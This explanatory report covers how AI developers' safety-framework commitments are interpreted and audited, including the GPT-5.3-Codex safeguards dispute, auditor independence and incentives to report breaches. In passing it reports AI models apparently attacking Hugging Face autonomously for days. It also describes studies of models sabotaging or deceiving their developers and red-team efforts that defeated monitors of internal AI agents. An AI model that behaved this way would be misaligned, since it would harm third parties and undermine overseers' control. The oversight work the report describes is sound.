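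The dispute concerns safeguards against misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research. OpenAI's framework sets out its cybersecurity rules in a table. At the High level, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and adds no further condition. In a neighbouring column explaining the risk, OpenAI wrote that a model able to bypass its technical restrictions could compromise OpenAI's ability to control other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for something like a cyberattack.

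The Midas Project argued that a High rating was enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI said the safeguards were needed only when a model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It describes a system that monitors the company's internal use of Codex asynchronously and so cannot reliably stop a harmful action as it happens. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment. It also said it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on tests of related abilities as proxies. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

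OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. Its spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in the proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this, including members of the Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the framework. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

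The watchdog's reading fits the text better, because the column that lists the safeguards contains no exception for models without autonomy. Before the argument began, an outside reader had also written, in the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. OpenAI's reading is still plausible, because safeguards are meant to address risks and OpenAI had described this risk as depending on autonomy. The column is also headed "guidelines", which leaves some room to argue about how strictly the company meant each item.

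Another part of the framework counts against OpenAI's reading. It lists a model's inability to carry out tasks autonomously among the arguments the company might use to show that its protections against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI expected to make that argument in a safeguards report, rather than use it to claim that the safeguards weren't needed. OpenAI could have accepted the watchdog's reading, written the report and argued there that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to do severe harm. But it would have needed convincing evidence, and it had just admitted that its tests of autonomy were not robust.

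Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the system card does not clearly show whether the model had long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's simulated network attacks, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it.

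OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It lacked definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. For autonomy, it treated a lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. This difference is awkward because the abilities overlap. OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish, which seems very similar to the framework's example of long-range autonomy.

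The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. If a court adopted the watchdog's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own interpretation would not excuse the breach, because the law's good-faith exception covers only statements. A court might also have to decide whether the note in the system card clarified the rule or changed it. On the watchdog's reading, OpenAI had in effect announced a weaker rule just as it released a model that would have broken the original.

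The argument resumed in July after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI's models clearly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI would find it much harder to use its February defence for these models. The attack doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, because one of the attacking models was newly released and the other was a more capable, unreleased system.

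Safety experts also asked whether the attack showed that the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading supported this. But one route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown security holes "of all severity levels", and he acknowledged that it was unclear whether those used against Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold and promised a technical report after its review. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the attack had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. That response was sensible, but it did not settle what the framework had required in February.

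By then it was also less clear which document an outsider should check. In February Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under California law, but in July she called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published between the two articles, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, much as SB 53 does. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk could therefore fall under only one of the documents. A watchdog that quotes the wrong one might accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise that the state cannot enforce.

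### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the unseen evaluations

The second dispute of February 2026 concerned Google. Gallagher's account for the Midas Project is the source for both the accusation and Google's replies. On 12 February, Google released an upgraded version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which the model spends longer reasoning before it answers. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

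Gallagher quotes Google's framework as requiring evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations that confirmed the model was safe to launch.

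A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the upgraded Deep Think had run on the new model from the start. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google referred anyone who asked to the previous model's evaluations. The timing makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it. Google could have improved the mode while separately preparing a new model, and only internal records would show which model Deep Think used that week.

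The rise in the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 85% is good evidence that performance had risen materially, though it may exaggerate the effect of the update. The higher score came from a mode with extra reasoning time and the lower one from the ordinary model, so some of the gap could come from the mode itself. The test also consists of abstract puzzles, and a large gain on them may not mean an equal gain in the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. But the clause, as Gallagher quotes it, refers to performance in general, so a gain this large would probably count even if those abilities rose less.

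The bigger obstacle for the watchdog is that the quoted clause requires Google to run evaluations, and Google says it ran them. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment in Google DeepMind's framework to publish the results. Google may therefore have followed the clause completely without showing the public any results, or it may have run a few hurried tests that a careful auditor would reject. An outsider cannot tell which, because a spokesperson would make the same statement in either case.

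If the upgraded Deep Think was a new or substantially modified model, California's SB 53 required Google to publish a transparency report by 12 February, whatever its framework promised. Whether Google owed that report is easier to settle than whether its internal tests were good enough, but someone would still need to establish what Google had changed. Gallagher mentions no response from a regulator.

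### Why openness can attract accusations

Much of the evidence against OpenAI came from its own system card, where it disclosed the High rating, the weakness of its internal monitoring and the lack of a robust test for autonomy. Without those disclosures, the Midas Project could still have asked about the safeguards, but OpenAI might have answered with a general assurance, as Google did. After both disputes, a cautious lawyer would probably advise other developers to disclose less in their system cards.

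A count of alleged breaches partly measures how much each developer publishes, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI behaved better or worse than Google. A company that reports every failed test and doubtful judgement gives critics more material than one that reports only a favourable conclusion. Comparing developers by the number of accusations would therefore be unfair, especially if the public treats a lack of disclosures as a clean record.

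Scorecards partly offset this by rewarding disclosure. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic their highest score for transparency about evaluation results, 77%, because it had committed to sharing them with the public, the government, its staff and its board. But rewarding publication can also favour large companies that publish more. Partly for this reason, Stelling and colleagues considered only frameworks, whereas SaferAI's 2024 ratings had drawn on everything that developers had published. A developer that adds detail to a system card might gain a few points on one scorecard but also give a prosecutor useful evidence.

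Watchdogs could discourage developers from staying silent by listing the commitments that no one can check because the developer has published too little. Google's Deep Think evaluations would belong on that list, whether or not Google ran them properly. To find out, an auditor would need access to the company's records to read the test reports and compare their dates with the launch date.

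## Auditing a developer from the inside

Homewood and colleagues explain how an outside reviewer with access to a developer's records could check whether the developer complies with its whole safety framework. They call this a compliance review, because "audit" usually suggests a legal duty and a more formal process, but the work is much the same.

### Agreeing the terms

The developer and the auditor first agree on the framework, the versions of it, the period, the models and the commitments that the audit will cover. These choices can determine the result. For example, an auditor who checked only Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would learn little about whether the company had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53 (Anthropic, 2026).

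Homewood and colleagues set out six questions to settle before work starts, and suggest answers at three levels of ambition.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| What evidence can they use? | Documents about how the company governs itself | The same, plus internal procedures and staff interviews | The same, plus observation of daily work and access to technical systems |
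| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework's own wording | Against a short list of controls | Against a detailed set of controls |
| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | The overall result to the public, a summary report to key stakeholders | A summary report to the public, detailed results to key stakeholders |
| Does a bad result delay development or release? | No | Yes, until the company complies in a few key areas | Yes, until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
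| When does the review happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

In a minimalist review, an accounting firm would read organisation charts and board minutes, and the company would announce that a review had happened. This would be cheap and expose few secrets, but outsiders would learn almost nothing about whether the company's safeguards work. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the first two levels in their first review.

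Even the comprehensive version would not delay a release over every breach. A company that had to fix every breach first would lose flexibility and be tempted to rush inadequate fixes, and its staff might turn against the reviews. The weakness of the compromise is that the company decides beforehand which areas are "key".

The answers also depend on each other. There is little point in hiring AI experts if they will see only organisation charts, and an auditor can't test detailed controls without detailed records.

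Annual reviews give staff time to prepare, so they may follow the rules mainly in audit season. A review before each major release would encourage staff to follow the rules when it matters most, but companies would resist the delay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance at regular intervals, carry out extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when they stopped being true.

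### Choosing an auditor

Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of firm on five qualities an auditor would need.

| Candidate | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR and Apollo Research | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
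| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

None of the candidates rates highly on both AI and compliance work, so Homewood and colleagues favour combining an accounting firm with an evaluation firm. The accountants could verify that somebody signed off a test before release, and the evaluators could judge whether the test was any good. Judging a test is hard even for specialists. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that we can learn much from results beyond the settings tested. The main drawback of a joint audit is that each firm could blame the other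 for a missed problem.

Lawyers differ from the other candidates because legal privilege may protect what they learn. A developer might therefore be more open with them, but it might also use the privilege to keep an unfavourable finding from a regulator.

Any auditor also creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, in which attackers stole a key giving access to public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reduce the risk by having auditors read the most sensitive documents on site and by logging which files they open.

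### Turning a promise into controls

Suppose a developer has promised to evaluate each major model before release and to have its head of safety approve the result. Anthropic's policy has a similar arrangement, in which a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions based on risk assessments.

An auditor can't test the promise as it stands, because it leaves open which models are major, which tests they need and what the head of safety must see before approving anything. The developer, or a firm it hires, breaks the promise into controls that an auditor can check, and four would cover most of it.

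| Control | Evidence | What would breach the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Staff decide whether each new model is major, using a written definition | The definition, the dated decisions and a list of every model in the deployment logs | A model met the definition but went out as a minor update, without the tests |
| Staff complete the required tests before release, on the version they will release | Test logs showing dates and model versions, and the release record | A test is missing, finished after the release or covered a materially different version |
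| The head of safety receives the full results | The raw results, the summary that the head of safety received and any messages about it | Staff left out a result that could have changed the decision |
| The release system blocks the model until the head of safety approves it | The dated approval, the system's permissions and a trial attempt to release a dummy model without approval | The model went out unapproved, or the approval came late or from someone without authority |

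A control can fail without the developer breaching its framework. If staff forget to record that a model is major but still run every test and obtain approval, the developer has kept its promise. The auditor should still report the lapse, because a missing record could lead someone to skip the tests next time.

The auditor should also compile the list of models from the deployment logs instead of accepting the safety team's list. A model that bypassed the process would probably be missing from that list, so every listed model could pass while the worst breach went unnoticed.

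Homewood and colleagues sort evidence into four types. Structural evidence, such as an organisation chart, would show that the company has a head of safety. Procedural evidence would include her approval email. Operational evidence, such as an interview, might reveal that she had ten minutes to read 200 pages. Technical evidence, such as system logs, would show whether the tests had finished when she signed. An auditor with only the first two types could easily conclude that the control worked.

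### How many cases to check

A developer may release only a few major models a year, so the auditor can check every one. Other controls operate thousands of times, as when managers must approve each request for access to model weights or staff must review every alert from a monitoring system. The auditor can check only a sample of these decisions, and small samples miss many failures.

Suppose that a control fails 5% of the time and an auditor checks 20 randomly chosen cases. The chance that all 20 look fine is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In general, if the failure rate is *p* and the sample contains *n* cases, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To bring that chance below 5%, the auditor needs 59 cases if the failure rate is 5%, and 299 if it is 1%.

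These figures assume a large pool of cases. If the pool held only 100, five of them failures, a sample of 20 would miss all five about 32% of the time, which is not much better.

A clean sample of 59 is decent evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. But 5% of 10,000 access approvals is 500, and a single bad one might be enough for someone to steal a model. For controls like this, the auditor would do better to search all the records automatically for obvious faults, such as access without an approval, and keep the sample for problems that need human judgement. The auditor should also look at cases where failure is more likely, such as approvals granted in the week before a rushed launch. These cases would not give a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, so the auditor should report them separately.

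### From findings to an opinion

Once the tests are complete, the auditor has to decide how serious each failure is. Homewood and colleagues mention a pass or fail grade, or a scale from compliant through partially compliant to noncompliant. In the example, an approval that came an hour late after a full set of tests would be a minor breach. Omitting the biological weapons test would be a serious breach even if the model later proved harmless.

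Real cases fall between these extremes. Besides the missed deadline and weak elicitation, Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance listed two other shortfalls. The company had replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy specified for testing autonomy without updating the policy's text, which the policy could be read as requiring. In another area, its tests were not designed to establish a sixfold "scaling buffer" mentioned in the policy, because its methods could not predict one with confidence. An auditor might treat the first as a technicality if the new tasks were better. The second seems more serious, since Anthropic had to rely on rough predictions for a safety margin that its policy had quantified. Anthropic judged that all the shortfalls posed minimal risk, which may well be right, but it was assessing its own compliance.

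The auditor then drafts a report. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the company a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions. They want reports to follow a standard format covering the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. The board would receive the full text, and the public would receive a summary or redacted version. Homewood and colleagues suggest the auditor could also write the summary, which would make it harder for the company to publish only the flattering parts.

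A useful opinion on the example would be specific. The auditor might conclude that the developer tested and approved five of its six major models as promised, but released the sixth two days before the head of safety approved it. The auditor could also describe the same facts as "substantially compliant", but the reader would learn much less from that.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

Two auditors could reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor has to rely less on the company's word.

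AAL-1 matches the best current practice in AI, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier developers. At this level the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. In the worked example, the auditor might test the model through access the developer provides and read the approval record the developer supplies.

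At AAL-2, the auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the whole company. The auditor would probably examine internal governance records and interview staff to investigate whether the head of safety really had the power to refuse. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The "comprehensive" compliance review that Homewood and colleagues describe would need similar access but cover only the company's own promises. A frontier AI audit would also compare the company's practices with regulations and industry best practice.

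AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-3 the auditor would make fewer assumptions and examine more of the company's systems and processes. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. This would require a way to confirm that it had not altered its logs or hidden a model. Records of how the company allocates its computing power might help, because a secret training run would use a lot of it. Brundage and colleagues call for research and trials to make such audits possible, including automated tools that could analyse information too sensitive for the auditor to see directly.

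Readers of an audit report should therefore check its assurance level before its verdict, because a developer could mislead its auditor and still get a clean result at AAL-1. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could carry out such audits, so they may gain from more auditing. They are also among the few people with experience of it.

### What outsiders have examined so far

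Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had both promised outside compliance reviews by 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. Anthropic does not promise in its current policy to publish the result of its annual procedural review, and there appears to be no published report of such a review, though a review may have taken place privately. Anthropic has been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that sets general requirements for managing AI systems. The certificate therefore doesn't show that the company kept the particular promises in its own policy.

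Outside reviewers have mostly examined how dangerous models are. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, OpenAI (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence about their capabilities and safeguards. An evaluator could do this well without checking whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework.

The most detailed public reviews concern Anthropic's reports on its own risks. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, meaning deliberate attempts by a model to undermine the company's work. The evidence included capability tests, an audit of the model's behaviour and information about safeguards. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, this time with an unredacted copy. Anthropic gave METR a revised version during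 the review, so METR produced a second review and explained how the two differed.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from automated research, which is that AI systems might greatly speed up AI development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR considered later changes and reached the same verdict.

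This was an adequacy finding, since Anthropic had kept its promise to publish a risk report.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can also request a review and must approve the reviewer. In August 2026 the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the Trust had not requested a review of the latest report. METR nevertheless reviewed two sections of that report, publishing its review of the misalignment section in October and of the automated research section in November.

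For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. It stated that the report's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers can't confirm this, but the statement is still useful because a false one would damage METR's reputation.

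Two other exercises came closer to testing a control. In March a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. By October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had done the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. If a developer's framework promises effective monitoring, both the developer and its auditor should want to know about these weaknesses, which the auditor would miss by checking only that the monitoring system was switched on.

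### Evaluators who move in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same pledge. Six METR employees had started at Anthropic by 15 October, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They normally have no access to customer data, legally privileged conversations or the design of the models. METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions within narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can complain publicly if it considers the redactions excessive.

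With this access and freedom, METR could check many of Anthropic's promises, although its main task is to assess risk. For instance, it might see whether staff ran a test before or after a decision to deploy a model.

OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz describes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
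- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

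Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but argues that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He seems to be right, judging by the published descriptions. Transluce comes closest because it will examine OpenAI's tests, but it will assess whether they are good, not whether OpenAI ran the ones it had promised. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. That is plausible, because the companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and working with an evaluator does not require a compliance audit. Developers covered by the Illinois law will not have this choice once its audit requirement begins in 2028.

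### Vague promises and silent staff

Some commitments are worded too loosely for even an auditor with excellent access to check. Homewood and colleagues cite an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, in which the company wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic would comply whether it consulted experts every time or never. They suggest replacing such clauses with conditions that would trigger a consultation, which an auditor could test.

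Other promises are firm but unclear. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have read every internal document and still not known whether misalignment safeguards were compulsory. The auditor would have had to choose its own interpretation, accept OpenAI's, or report that the commitment was untestable. Accepting the developer's reading is risky if the developer adopted it only after the problem arose. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the policy, so an auditor there should ask for dated records of those interpretations. A reading the officer wrote down months before a release deserves more weight than one that first appears during the audit.

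Interviews can fill gaps in the documents if staff speak freely. Homewood and colleagues give several reasons they might not. Employees may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. They may also stand to lose money. In one experiment that Homewood and colleagues cite, people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared the rewards. Employees who own shares in a developer have a similar shared interest in an on-time release. Staff may also fear creating evidence for a lawsuit. If they expect an auditor to read their messages, they may move sensitive conversations somewhere that leaves no record.

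In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. The public evidence does not show who is right, but an employee who only suspects that Balesni is right still has a strong reason to say less in an audit interview.

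The Apollo agreement bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but an employee's account of something that left no documents might never reach the public.

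If auditors interview many people privately, managers can't easily work out who said what. Homewood and colleagues also recommend that companies explain exactly what staff may share with a reviewer. After the dismissals, a written list of permitted disclosures would probably reassure OpenAI's staff more than a general statement of support for evaluators. Where possible, the auditor should treat what staff say as a lead and look for a log or message that confirms it. Protected channels for whistleblowers can also help, especially for staff the auditor never meets.

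### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Homewood and colleagues warn that small audit firms may face more pressure to keep their clients, because each client provides more of their income. Auditors also need to protect their reputations, which gives them a reason to resist this pressure. An accounting firm with thousands of clients has much to lose from a scandal, but a specialist with three clients might suffer more from losing one of them.

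Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Accenture, illustrates the problem. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Faculty might still produce a tough report, but it would be criticising one of Accenture's important partners. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's own rules for reviewers of its risk reports appear stricter than its arrangement with Accenture. They bar any organisation with a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company says it should avoid teams that depend entirely on work from AI developers.

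Philanthropic money removes some of this pressure. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and Anthropic has discussed pilot projects with nonprofits that would use their own funds. But an evaluator that takes no fee still needs the developer to give it access. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. METR rightly disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers could not know whether OpenAI had asked for changes.

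Evaluators have since bargained for more freedom. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators on 5 October, ten days before METR's arrangement at Anthropic became public. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it already knew would control their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. A right of approval is most worrying with new evaluators, which have the least bargaining power and no record of independence to defend.

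The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants. State rules required these plants to have yearly pollution audits, and each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. For about half the plants, selected at random, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent independent teams to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

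Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reductions.

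The researchers introduced several changes together, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. Paying auditors from a central fund might have done little if the plants had still picked them. The repeat measurements may also have mattered a great deal, since an auditor who expects to be checked has less to gain from inventing a number.

Illinois has adopted only part of this model, since the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Under a system closer to the Gujarat experiment, a state would charge developers a levy, use it to pay auditors a fixed rate, and assign the auditors from an approved list. The auditor register that California considered in AB 1405 could have supplied such a list. Brundage and colleagues propose related safeguards: standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, waiting periods for people moving between developers and audit firms,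 and a body to oversee auditors.

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat because few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and many of those already have ties to one. The state could exclude any auditor with a conflict and choose among the rest, but sometimes only one might be left. A multi-year appointment that the developer can't cancel would be a reasonable second best, because the auditor could report bad news in the first year and still keep the job for the next.

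Repeat checks would be easier to copy. A second auditor could repeat a random fifth of the first auditor's control tests using the same records. This would work well for factual questions, such as whether the head of safety approved a model before its release, but less well for judgements about whether a safeguard was good enough, since two honest experts might disagree and there is no physical measurement to repeat.

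## When it pays a developer to look for, report or hide a breach

Even a thorough audit will miss some breaches, so a lot depends on how hard a developer looks for them itself and whether it reports or hides the ones it finds. Economists and legal scholars have studied these choices since the 1990s, mostly in cases of pollution, dangerous products and corporate crime. Their reasoning applies to AI developers too, although a developer probably has more to fear from publicity and lawsuits than from fines.

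### Reporting a breach or hiding it

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider someone who has broken a rule and can either confess or risk being caught. A rational offender will confess if the fine for confessing is no higher than the fine for getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A firm with a one in ten chance of being fined $1 million would confess if the fine for confessing were $100,000 or less. If the regulator sets the reduced fine at exactly $100,000, breaking the rule costs the firm as much on average as it would without the discount, so the discount doesn't encourage more offences. The regulator also saves the expense of finding the firms that confess.

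This model includes only penalties that the state imposes. A developer that admits to skipping a biological weapons test may also lose customers, attract lawsuits and face closer scrutiny. Let *F* be the fine if someone discovers a hidden breach, *L* the developer's other losses once the breach becomes public, *p* the chance of discovery, and *r* the fine after a self-report. A public report costs *r* + *L*. Hiding the breach costs *p*(*F* + *L*) on average. Reporting therefore pays if

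*r* + *L* ≤ *p*(*F* + *L*).

In an invented case, the fine *F* is $1 million, the developer's other losses *L* are $50 million, and the chance of discovery *p* is 0.1. Hiding the breach costs the developer 0.1 × $51 million, or $5.1 million on average. Reporting it publicly costs $50 million even if the regulator waives the fine, so hiding it is much cheaper. Waiving the fine would make reporting cheaper only if the chance of discovery were at least about 98%, or if the other losses were below about $111,000.

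A developer might choose to report a breach if it could do so confidentially. Suppose that telling the regulator privately would cost $4 million in total, including answering questions, making repairs and paying any reduced fine. Reporting would then cost less than hiding the breach, which has an expected cost of $5.1 million. The state could instead raise the fine for hidden breaches to at least $450 million, which would bring the expected cost of hiding one to at least 0.1 × ($450 million + $50 million), or $50 million. Current state laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, far below that level.

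Confidential reporting costs a developer less than hiding only if the report is almost certain to stay confidential. A 3% chance of the report becoming public and costing the developer $50 million would raise the expected cost of reporting to about $5.4 million, making hiding cheaper again. So a developer's lawyers would want to know who could demand the regulator's files.

Too much leniency can also weaken the incentive to avoid breaches. A confidential report costs the developer $4 million, less than the $5.1 million it previously expected to lose from a breach. By Kaplow and Shavell's logic, the regulator should set the total cost of reporting at about $5.1 million. Guerrero and Innes found that limited protection for American firms that audited themselves tended to reduce pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

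Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why offenders still stay silent. The discount may be too small. Some offenders underestimate the penalty or the chance of getting caught, or don't realise they have broken a rule. Others know they are unusually unlikely to get caught. This last reason is a particular problem with AI developers, because they know much better than the regulator how likely a breach is to be discovered. If the developer in the example knew the real chance of discovery was 2%, hiding the breach would cost it only about $1 million on average, less than even the confidential report.

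### Why looking can count against a developer

A developer can report only the breaches it knows about. Looking for them takes staff time and produces emails, test results and witnesses that someone may later use against the company.

American companies are generally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the company tried to prevent them. Jennifer Arlen, a legal scholar, pointed out in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a company's efforts to detect such crimes can increase its own chance of conviction. In *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2012), she concludes that companies will have a reason to detect, report and cooperate only if they expect a lower penalty for doing so, even after allowing for the greater risk of punishment.

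By that standard, even a large discount can be too small. Suppose that investigating a suspected breach raises the chance of a penalty from 10% to 40%. If the regulator halves the penalty, the company's expected penalty is still twice what it would have been without an investigation. The discount would have to exceed 75% to leave the company better off.

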